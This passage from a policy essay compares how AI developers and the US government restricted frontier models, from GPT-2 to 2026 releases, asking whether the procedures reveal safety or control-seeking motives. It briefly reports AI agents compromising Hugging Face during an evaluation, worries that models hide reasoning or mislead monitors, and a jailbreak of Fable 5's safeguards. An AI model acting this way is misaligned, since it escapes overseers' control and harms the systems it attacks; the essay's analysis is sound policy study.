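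The last reply is that insincere restrictors may still be bound by the checks they adopt. In Spence's example, education signals ability without making anyone more productive, but a binding appeals body changes what a restrictor can do. If every developer accepted one, observers would learn nothing about motives from it, though it would still be a useful safeguard because rivals and critics could get wrongful exclusions reversed.

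This applies only to checks that can stop the restrictor, since an advisory panel does little to constrain or identify a control-seeker. It also depends on how easily the next leaders can abolish the checks. Removing a working check takes a new decision, and the restrictor can't blame the check's absence on haste. An observer may learn a good deal when a company tries to remove a binding review, even if they learned little when the company adopted it.

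### Where the four views part

Past restrictions can settle some of the disagreement. If developers' procedures were nearly identical, they would carry no information about motive, and the sceptics would be right for practical purposes. If procedures differed only because some models were more dangerous, the differences could be ordinary safety practice. The procedural view holds only if developers restricted similarly dangerous models in different ways, for reasons other than their size or haste.

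Using procedure to tell control-seeking from safety practice also requires that procedural differences predict abuse. Restrictions on frontier AI are too recent to provide much of a record, but governments have long claimed emergency powers and put up trade barriers in the name of safety, sometimes in bad faith. If the abusive cases tended to lack end dates, outside review or equal treatment from the start, observers of AI have some reason to look for the same gaps. If the abusers' procedures looked like everyone else's, the case is stronger for treating narrow access itself as the warning and overseeing everyone who holds a dangerous capability.

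## Developers' restrictions from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra, compared on their procedures

Eight restrictions that developers have imposed since 2019 have enough public documentation to compare on the seven procedural features. OpenAI imposed six, and Anthropic and Google one each. The relevant facts in each case are what danger the developer claimed, who tested for it, who kept access and by what criteria, how the developer expected the restriction to end, and what happened next.

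### GPT-2's four stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text, but published only the smallest of its four versions. That version had 124 million parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model's weights. OpenAI published the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million-parameter version in August and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November.

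OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news and spam or to impersonate others, but much of its concern was about later models. RUSI quotes Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that people could use the technology for disinformation or propaganda if it matured, which he expected within a year or two. OpenAI was trying to establish staged release as a practice before it was badly needed.

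OpenAI also gave the larger versions to outside research groups before it published them. Researchers at Cornell University tested how credible readers found the model's text, and a group at the Middlebury Institute studied whether extremists could adapt the model. OpenAI had no published threshold for withholding a model, but in February it promised to discuss its strategy again within six months. It did so in August. In November it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far and published the full model.

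By the time OpenAI published the weights of the full-size GPT-2, the restriction protected very little, because two graduate students had published their own replica in August. Publishing the weights permanently ended OpenAI's control of the model, and a company that wanted lasting control would not have done that. GPT-2 is therefore the closest of the eight cases to a demonstrably sincere one. A sceptic could still reply that OpenAI lost little by giving away a nine-month-old model that already had a public replica.

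### GPT-3, Microsoft and the GPT-4 report

OpenAI did not publish the weights of GPT-3. From June 2020 it offered the model to customers through an API, with a waiting list that lasted until November 2021. It gave three reasons for this: sales would pay for research, few outsiders could afford to run such a large model, and OpenAI could respond more easily to misuse. Only the last is about safety. OpenAI's researchers discussed possible misuse in the paper that introduced the model.

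In September 2020 Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Other customers could still use the API, but only Microsoft could take the underlying model and build it into its own products. A safety-minded developer might well share a model with a single trusted recipient, but an exclusive licence also commits the developer to refusing everyone else, however careful they are. Microsoft's interest in a return on its investment easily explains that commitment, and safety doesn't. This is the clearest sign of a motive other than safety in any of the eight cases, though the motive looks commercial.

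OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, published in March 2023, withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons. Paying customers could use GPT-4, and more than 50 outside experts had tested it for dangers, so OpenAI was mainly restricting knowledge of how it had built the model.

An observer can't tell how much safety and competition each mattered, because both are reasons to withhold the same details. OpenAI could have helped by saying which details were dangerous and which were merely valuable to rivals. It promised to share more with third parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness, but the report didn't name those parties or set a date.

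### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic made a much more specific claim about Mythos Preview in April 2026, writing that the model had found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

Anthropic couldn't publish flaws that nobody had fixed yet, so it faced the sceptics' objection about secret evidence. It partly solved this problem by publishing cryptographic hashes of its descriptions of many of these flaws. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it is practically impossible to write a different document with the same code. When Anthropic reveals a flaw, anyone can therefore check that it had written the description by April. Until then, outsiders can't tell from the hash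 how serious the flaw is.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested Mythos Preview and found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks and could discover and exploit vulnerabilities on its own. Among the eight cases, this is the best independent support for a claimed danger.

The announcement named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic extended access to more than 40 other organisations. The partners also included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Safety alone doesn't require including business partners, though these companies also maintain software that billions of people use. Google is also one of Anthropic's main competitors in frontier models, so a company trying to monopolise the capability would have had good reason to leave it out.

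Every partner used the model through Anthropic or a cloud provider, without receiving the weights, so Anthropic could still withdraw access. In the terms used earlier, the partners were several holders who depended on the restrictor. Shevlane's case for structured access recommends the same arrangement for safety reasons, so it doesn't count strongly against Anthropic.

In April Anthropic did not publish its criteria for choosing partners. They became clearer on 2 June, when it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners it could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet security requirements. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites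 a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access too.

That brought the total to roughly 200, although Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. It added that selective access let the companies earn money from hacking tools while keeping them from criminals. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and planned to charge participants afterwards.

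Anthropic's restriction was to end once it had developed safeguards strong enough for general release. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them yet. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards. The release doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier statement, because Anthropic had wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, and it told Axios that Fable 5's were deliberately conservative. But a developer that judges whether its own condition has been met can decide that it has whenever release suits its plans. Anthropic used that freedom to widen access, whereas a control-seeking developer would probably use it to delay release.

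Anthropic also promised in April to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. By early June, it had reported that partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the top tier of a larger scheme. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists factors it considers for each applicant, such as what they do, whether Anthropic can confirm their identity, and whether anyone could compel them to hand over access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. This is reassuring for anyone worried about coups, since those customers are well placed to turn hacking tools against their own country's institutions.

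The programme is better documented than Glasswing was, but Anthropic can narrow or withdraw any grant and describes no way to appeal. In April it had suggested that an independent body might be best suited to run such work in the medium term. Six months later Anthropic still decided who got access, and it reviewed new applicants for the top tier together with the US government. *Cut Off*, by the policy writer Anton Leicht, explains why a government might be a biased reviewer. An intelligence agency that secretly exploits unpatched flaws would want to know which of them a model can find before anyone fixes them.

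### OpenAI's trusted-access releases

Nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI restricted a model because of a different danger. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) presented a model for biology and drug discovery and cited the need for safeguards against biological misuse. At first, OpenAI offered it only to qualified business customers in the United States. They had to be doing legitimate research with clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit access to approved staff.

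OpenAI reported how useful GPT-Rosalind was, but not how much it might help someone make a weapon. In a test with the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, the best of the model's ten attempts at predicting how RNA sequences would function ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts. GPT-Rosalind beat OpenAI's general model GPT-5.4 on only 6 of the 11 research tasks in LABBench2. These results don't establish that GPT-Rosalind was much more dangerous than GPT-5.4.

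Offering access only to American customers is also hard to explain by danger alone. A Swiss drug company isn't obviously more likely to build a weapon than an American one, though OpenAI may have found American customers easier to vet. OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, almost five months after the launch, and began charging in October. It stated no right of appeal for applicants it turned down, but wrote on its *Request access* form that they might be eligible later.

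When Anthropic released Fable 5, OpenAI already had a vetting scheme for cybersecurity users that gave approved defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails. In August, OpenAI split the scheme into two tiers (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware, while Daybreak Red also covers developing exploits and authorised test attacks on systems.

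The criteria are public but leave OpenAI a great deal of discretion. OpenAI considers applicants' identity, the risks, the intended use and whether the applicants can "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A purchase alone doesn't guarantee access. Individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red, but some may have it "as an exception", and OpenAI does not explain how it grants exceptions. The gap is small, but a company restricting access could use this kind of gap to favour its allies.

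OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra came closer to applying a test set in advance. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published rules for dangerous models, defines a "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra had reached it.

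OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the result was contaminated, which can happen when a model has seen a test's answers in training. So it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. OpenAI used internal and external testers to attack its safeguards but made the designation itself.

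OpenAI also restricted its own work after its agents compromised the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. It paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and held back a large training run until 28 August. It monitors internal use of its models much as it monitors customers' use of Astra. This is the only one of the eight cases in which the developer, in explaining a restriction, describes limits on its own use, although it does not say whether executives can override them.

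OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but give its most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers at first, then to Daybreak Blue customers. It declined to give a time frame for the broad release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). By late November Astra was available for general use with standard safeguards, but more than eleven weeks after the announcement only Daybreak Red customers could use it with fewer refusals. OpenAI said it was working on extending this access to Daybreak Blue customers.

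The delay might mean that the safeguards were hard to build or that OpenAI was in no hurry. OpenAI applied the same limit to GPT-6.1 Sol and both GPT-6.2 models, but let Blue customers use GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with fewer refusals. This suggests that OpenAI is following a rule based on capability, though the company doesn't say why it placed each model where it did.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and restricted it for only 13 days, starting with vetted cybersecurity partners in its Fairwind programme. The partners could not resell or share their access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. A Google product lead said the limited start gave the company more confidence in the rollout and got the model to defenders quickly. Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled* adds that Google was working to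 prevent cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear misuse and taking part in the US government's voluntary review of models before release.

Google gave no end date for its restriction. Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, reported that access would expand to Google AI Ultra subscribers once Google considered the model robust enough. As with Anthropic's safeguards, the company itself would judge whether it had met the condition. Thousands of Google's own staff already used Argon, and one team's AI agents had found ways to free more than 300 tebibytes of memory in Google's data centres.

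On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* pointed out that users of the free Gemini service still couldn't use the model. Price now kept them out. An observer who looked only at how many people lacked access would have found it harder to see that the safety restriction had ended.

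### Scores on the seven features

The table scores each case on the features defined earlier. "Yes" means that the developer did what one would expect of safety practice, "partly" that it did so with a significant gap, and "no" that it did not. "Silent" means that the developer's announcements and the reporting on the case don't settle the question. The scores are judgements, and another reader could reasonably score several of them differently.

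| Case | Several independent holders | Limits on leaders | Criteria published beforehand | End condition or review date | Appeal or outside review | Disclosure | Equal treatment at a cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Yes | Silent | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Silent |
| GPT-3 | Partly | Silent | Partly | No | Silent | Yes | Silent |
| GPT-4 report | No | Silent | No | No | Partly | Yes | Silent |
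| Mythos Preview | Partly | Silent | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| GPT-Rosalind | Partly | Silent | Partly | No | Silent | Yes | Silent |
| Daybreak cyber models | Partly | Silent | Partly | No | Silent | Yes | Partly |
| Astra's cyber functions | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Partly | Silent | Silent | Partly | Partly | Yes | Silent |

In the column for independent holders, "partly" means outsiders could use the capability but nearly all of them depended on the developer's permission. GPT-3 and Mythos Preview get the same score, although Microsoft's exclusive licence makes GPT-3 more worrying. In the column for review, "partly" means outsiders tested the model or gave advice but had no known power to reverse the decision. Mythos Preview gets no credit for criteria because Anthropic's published rules hadn't required the restriction, and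 the company explained its choice of partners only later. Google had published thresholds for dangerous capabilities before it restricted Argon, but it's unclear whether any of them prompted the restriction.

The restrictions differ mainly in who keeps access, whether criteria were set beforehand, and whether there is an end condition or review date. The developers disclosed every restriction, and no developer is known to have accepted a review that could overrule it. The record contains almost nothing about leaders' access, which Forethought considers one of the most important things to know.

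The procedures also vary by date. OpenAI had no thresholds in 2019, when hardly anyone had thought of setting them, but by 2026 it had them for several kinds of danger. The vetting schemes have also become more alike. By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both sorted security professionals into tiers, published broad eligibility factors and reserved the final decision for themselves. Sceptics worry that publishing criteria will become so routine that readers can infer little about a developer from it, and this could be the start of that.

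### Similar models, different restrictions

Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber are the best pair for comparing similarly dangerous models. Leicht describes the two as reportedly similar in capability. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public entirely, while OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 on general sale with guardrails and restricted only the less guarded version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to vetted defenders.

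Anthropic's restriction was therefore much broader, though the difference in danger was apparently small. Anthropic says its safeguards weren't ready, and its later behaviour supports this, because it released a model of the same class once it had some. Leicht suggests a shortage of computing power as another possible cause. Frontier models need so much of it that developers can't serve everyone, and Anthropic was short enough to seek deals for other companies' data centres, including one run by its rival xAI. A company in that position might find a small launch convenient however dangerous the model was.

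Leicht also expects developers to restrict access because of distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one. He thinks developers can't recover their research costs if rivals copy a model within about six months. This gives them a commercial reason to vet customers, and the vetting would look much like a safety measure. None of these explanations involves control-seeking, so the difference between the two companies, though real, is weak evidence about whether either wanted power over others.

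The length of the restrictions doesn't match the danger of the models either. OpenAI took nine months to publish all of GPT-2, which was far less capable than any of the 2026 models, while Google opened Argon to paying customers in under two weeks. But OpenAI can't take back the weights it published, while Google can withdraw the access it sold, so comparing only the lengths would be unfair to OpenAI.

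### Eight cases and no verdict

Nobody has established that any of these restrictions was control-seeking. That would probably take evidence from inside a company, such as messages from its leaders about using a safety claim to shut out rivals. Without at least a few confirmed cases, nobody can estimate how often control-seeking developers lack a given feature, which is the numerator of the likelihood ratio. The record can therefore show that procedures vary but not how accurately they indicate motive.

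The lack of a verdict doesn't clear anyone. It would be circular to treat all eight cases as sincere and then conclude that their procedures show what sincerity looks like. But an observer can provisionally assume they are sincere to find the most that a missing feature could matter.

None of the eight developers' restrictions came with a known binding review. If all eight were sincere and 69% of sincere restrictions lacked such a review, all eight would lack one about 5% of the time (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). A share much below 69% would make the record very surprising. At 69%, a missing review is at most about 1.45 times (1/0.69) as likely from a control-seeking developer as from a sincere one, which would raise a 2% suspicion of control-seeking to at most 2.9%.

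This calculation treats the cases as independent, but six of them come from OpenAI, whose habits probably carry over from one model to the next. Counting each company once gives three cases instead of eight. The lowest plausible share then falls to about 37%, the highest ratio rises to about 2.7, and the 2% suspicion could reach 5.2%. Even on this count, the absence of a binding review is a weak sign today.

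The same reasoning doesn't limit how much observers could learn from a feature a developer does adopt. Astra's published threshold might be strong evidence of good faith if control-seeking developers hardly ever set measurable thresholds, or no evidence at all if they set them as often as other developers. The record contains no evidence about which is true.

The sample is also biased because it includes only restrictions that somebody announced, so disclosure was almost certain to score perfectly. Anthropic's brief policy of silently degrading some answers from Fable 5 shows that undisclosed limits occur, and an observer can't count the ones nobody found.

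### Keeping the strongest models inside

Future restrictions may be harder to compare, because developers might never release their strongest models. Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November 2026. Mills reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. People at both companies were discussing whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

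Business customers and scientists might still get some of the results while the companies keep the models. According to Business Today's summary of the report, one option is to offer limited access through enterprise, scientific and mathematical applications without releasing the models' full capabilities.

Keeping the models internal would be the most exclusive access in the record, and the people who favour it appear to do so because they are afraid of the models. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety and release too much. People who fear coups worry that leaders will keep too much for themselves, so a chief executive who agreed to keep the models internal could satisfy the employees but alarm people worried about coups.

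The danger has also changed. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly to prevent misuse by outsiders, but Mills's sources also worried that models were escaping human control, such as by hiding their reasoning or misleading monitors about it. Keeping a model inside the company does much less to prevent that, because the company's own staff still run it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were unreleased OpenAI models.

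Anthropic's spokesperson made a similar point in reply to Mills, saying that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company is also responsible for its own use of the model. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company's new safety requirements could slow releases.

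These replies suggest a way to judge a developer that keeps its best model to itself. If the developer says the model is hard to control, it has as much reason to limit its own use as to refuse customers. A company that refused customers on those grounds while its leaders used the model freely would contradict its own explanation.

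## The restrictions of June 2026: the same models limited by the developer and by the government

In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government restricted the same two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, within days of each other. The models share one set of weights, so the level of danger, which confounds most comparisons of this kind, was nearly the same for both restrictions. No other pair of restrictions is as closely matched in this respect.

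The comparison still has serious limits. Unlike a company, which can only refuse service, a government can compel obedience. Anthropic acted on its own tests before a launch, while the government acted on a report that someone had bypassed the safeguards. The government also knew what Anthropic had said about the model's dangers, so its decision was not independent. The episode lasted only a few weeks. Differences in procedure may therefore come from whether a company or a government imposed the restriction, or from what triggered it, rather than from motive.

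### From the executive order to the return of Fable 5

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on 2 June. It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government a powerful model up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of hacking ability. The order stated that the scheme did not authorise compulsory licensing.

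On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5 for everyone, and Mythos 5 for the vetted defenders in Project Glasswing. When Fable 5's filters flagged a request involving hacking, biology, chemistry or suspected distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user got a notice. Anthropic expected this to affect fewer than 5% of sessions. On 11 June it apologised for another limit that it had hidden from affected users.

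At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model, in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

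On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Bove (2026) described the settlement as a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

### The limit that users could not see

The hidden limit applied to people who used Fable 5 to develop frontier language models, for example by designing AI chips or building software that spreads training across many machines. Anthropic handled distillation separately and notified the users it flagged, although the Stimson Center described the hidden limit as a limit on distillation.

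Willison (2026) quoted the system card's original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective on these requests, for instance by altering the user's prompt or steering the model's internal computations, rather than pass the requests to another model. The user would get a worse answer without knowing why. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

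Anthropic's reason for the limit was the safety concern that it would speed up other developers, who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. But Anthropic also pointed out that its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, and a heading in the system card refers to "competitive use safeguards". A company that only wanted to protect its lead would have imposed much the same limit, so the limit alone isn't enough to tell the two motives apart.

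Some details favour the safety explanation. Anthropic itself disclosed the policy, which a company trying to sabotage its rivals in secret would be unlikely to do. It also gave a practical reason for hiding the limit during use. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it for weaknesses, while an invisible one could be narrower and ready sooner, with few false alarms.

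Other details fit the commercial explanation better. Anthropic planned to let vetted users past the cybersecurity and biology limits, but it announced no such exemption for AI developers. If it was worried about developers with poor safeguards, it had a reason to exempt those with good ones. If it was worried about the overall pace of AI development, its own research added to that pace, yet its staff used Mythos 5 extensively before release. Concern for safety can explain both the missing exemption and the internal use if Anthropic trusted its own safeguards more than any competitor's. But then Anthropic was judging the safety of competitors it stood to gain from restricting.

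Andrew Ng, who once worked at Google Brain, accepted the limits on hacking and bioweapons but thought Anthropic was using safety arguments against potential competitors. In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, he compared the AI-development limit to Google barring people from using its search engine to research a rival one. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thought the motive might be partly competitive and partly about safety, and considered it legitimate either way.

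The secrecy does not help distinguish the motives either. A developer that unknowingly gets worse help loses more time than one that gets a refusal, which suits anyone who wants to slow it down, whatever their motive. The secrecy does show that Anthropic gave too little weight to its own mistakes. It expected to weaken its answers to about 300 of every million requests. If one in ten of those were flagged wrongly, 30 requests would have wrongly received worse answers, and nobody affected would have known to complain or switch to another model.

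Anthropic's launch post did not mention the limit. Researchers protested after a reader, Jonathon Ready, drew attention to it in the 319-page system card. Two days after the launch, Anthropic made the limit visible but kept it in place, with the same fallback to Opus 4.8. The disclosure in the system card was easy to miss, but it gave outsiders enough information to object, and they got the change without having to establish why Anthropic had imposed the limit.

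### The dispute over the jailbreak

David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, gave the government's account on X on 13 June. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), he wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak in Fable 5, meaning a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. In a passage that Reece (2026) quotes, Sacks called the request reasonable and said the government had acted reluctantly.

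Anthropic had published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) the evening before. The company wrote that the government's letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass, and that recalling models over such findings would halt almost all new releases if it became the general standard.

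On 30 June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and that in one case it had written code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tested other models on the same material, three less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried on the exploit could reproduce it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report and access to the models could check it.

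The two accounts may conflict less than Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, thought when he argued that they can't both be true (Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*). Anthropic could have considered the finding trivial, declined to withdraw the model, and then received a formal letter that gave no details. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reported that Anthropic defended its decision by saying the jailbreak wasn't serious. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained that the company had dismissed the finding as isolated, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The open questions are what exactly officials asked for, how long they gave Anthropic, and what evidence they showed it beforehand.

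Anthropic's tests suggest that this bypass gave attackers little, but the government may still have had reason to worry, because a safeguard that fails on a harmless task might also fail on a dangerous one that weaker models can't do. Anthropic itself had predicted that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, and had disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, concluded that there had been no real jailbreak but that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down anyway.

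Suspicion of the government rests mostly on an earlier dispute. Anthropic had objected to military use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, the government had designated it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic was contesting that designation in court. Sacks denied that this dispute motivated the directive. Reece replied that mistrust between the two sides must have had some influence, which is plausible but hard to test.

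How the restriction ended fits both readings too. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, government testers agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The government then lifted the controls, as one would expect if the jailbreak had been its real concern.

But Anthropic also made promises that went beyond the jailbreak. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the government dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic promised earlier access to its models for testing, advance copies of its threat reports, computing power for government research, and staff to work on "shared government priorities". Worry about safeguards explains the testing well,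 but it is a weaker explanation for the computing power and staff. Anthropic described the commitments as partly a continuation of existing work, so they may not have been a condition of getting its models back.

Much of the evidence is not public. Tom's Hardware also reported that a Chinese group had accessed the model, and if officials had secret evidence of that, they had a stronger reason to act than the Amazon report. Krikorian wrote that the administration told its own AI testing unit to stop publishing while it carried out the order. Even a full transcript of the calls between Amodei and the officials wouldn't show whether the officials would have made the same requests of a company they liked.

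### Procedure compared

The table includes OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the government had OpenAI release in stages later that month.

| | Anthropic's visible limits | Anthropic's hidden limit | The directive | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Users notified each time | In the system card only | Order known, but no specific reason in the letter | Reason given by an unnamed source |
| Published threshold | Only for chemical and biological weapons | None | None | None |
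| Way to contest | Vetted access for some users | None while hidden | The courts, in theory | None known |
| Breadth | Under 5% of sessions | About 0.03% of traffic | Every user, in practice | Everyone but approved customers |
| Duration | Open-ended | Reversed after two days | 18 days | About two weeks |

Of these restrictions, Anthropic's visible limits were the best disclosed, but even they did not closely follow a published rule. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached its threshold for helping to create novel biological weapons. It restricted most biology questions anyway, because it was much less sure of that judgement than it had been with earlier models. A safety-minded developer might well do this, but outsiders couldn't have predicted the restriction from the published threshold.

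The government had no official threshold to apply because it issued the directive only ten days into the 60 days it had allowed for creating one, and haste is a fair excuse. An official later gave Axios a rough standard, saying that other models posed no national security threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration.

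That bar was hard to check. According to Krikorian, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated multi-step cyberattack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three of ten. A difference of one attempt in ten could easily be chance. The government left GPT-5.5 on sale, which looks like unequal treatment if those results reflect the models' real abilities. But Mythos could still have been much better at kinds of attack that the simulation didn't test.

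The danger also does not explain the directive's breadth well. The directive shut out a vetted defender in Britain, while an American criminal could in principle have kept access. The choice of legal tool is probably a better explanation, because export controls restrict foreigners' access. Krikorian called them the fastest and least accountable tool available, and cited a Reuters report that the Commerce Department had never used this power before. More than 80 security leaders objected that the shutdown took tools away from defenders without removing the risk.

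Mowshowitz thought Anthropic would plausibly win a lawsuit against the order but could not bring one in practice. A lawsuit might well have outlasted the restriction, and Anthropic would have been suing officials whose goodwill it needed for its next launch. One person told Axios that companies would not cross the White House and called the arrangement "a de-facto licensing regime". Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

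Outsiders also did not know when the directive would end. In late June, a prediction market cited by Mowshowitz put the chance that the government would rescind the ban on foreigners by 30 June at only 14%, and the government rescinded it that day. On 10 July, a Business Standard columnist wrote that Mythos 5 was still restricted to approved partners. Anthropic had always limited the model to vetted users, so by then an outsider could hardly tell how much of the restriction was the government's and how much was the company's.

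### GPT-5.6 and the charge of targeting

On 25 June Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government would approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer. He said this was not OpenAI's preferred long-term arrangement. Mowshowitz's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* quotes a source who told Axios that the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

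The AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish called the intervention decent evidence that the government was not simply targeting Anthropic. If officials had wanted only to punish Anthropic, they would have had little reason to hold back its main competitor.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an observer thought the government was equally likely to be singling out Anthropic or applying a general policy to very capable models. If the government had an 80% chance of restricting GPT-5.6 under a general policy, but only a 20% chance if it was singling out Anthropic, then seeing GPT-5.6 restricted would lower the observer's probability that it was singling out Anthropic from 50% to 20%.

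The restriction on OpenAI makes a grudge against Anthropic a less likely explanation, but doesn't rule it out, because a government with a grudge might also have restricted OpenAI to answer the accusation of bias. The two companies were also treated differently. OpenAI had to delay a launch but could serve approved customers, while Anthropic lost every customer of a model it had already released. That difference may reflect timing rather than hostility, since recalling a product is more disruptive than delaying one. Mowshowitz expected Anthropic to face more suspicion than OpenAI in future, though he thought the gap would be manageable.

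Restricting OpenAI too is evidence that the government wasn't acting on a grudge, but it barely helps an observer tell whether the government was sincerely pursuing a general safety policy or seeking power over the whole industry. It would have restricted both companies in either case.

Officials who can approve customers one at a time have considerable leverage over a developer, whatever they intend to do with it. Dean Ball, in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted, explained that developers recover much of a frontier model's cost in the few months after release, before rivals catch up. Each week of delay uses up part of that period, so officials can cost a developer a great deal of money without formally banning anything.

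The approval process also did not limit what OpenAI could do with GPT-5.6 internally. Andrew Curran, a commentator quoted by Mowshowitz, expected a steadily widening gap between the models the public can use and those the companies have. Mowshowitz thought the first few weeks of delay would do little harm, because companies need some of that time for other work, but that delays of several months would be dangerous. The directive did restrict internal access at Anthropic, but only for foreign employees. If Anthropic applied that rule, fewer people would have been able to notice a colleague misusing the model.

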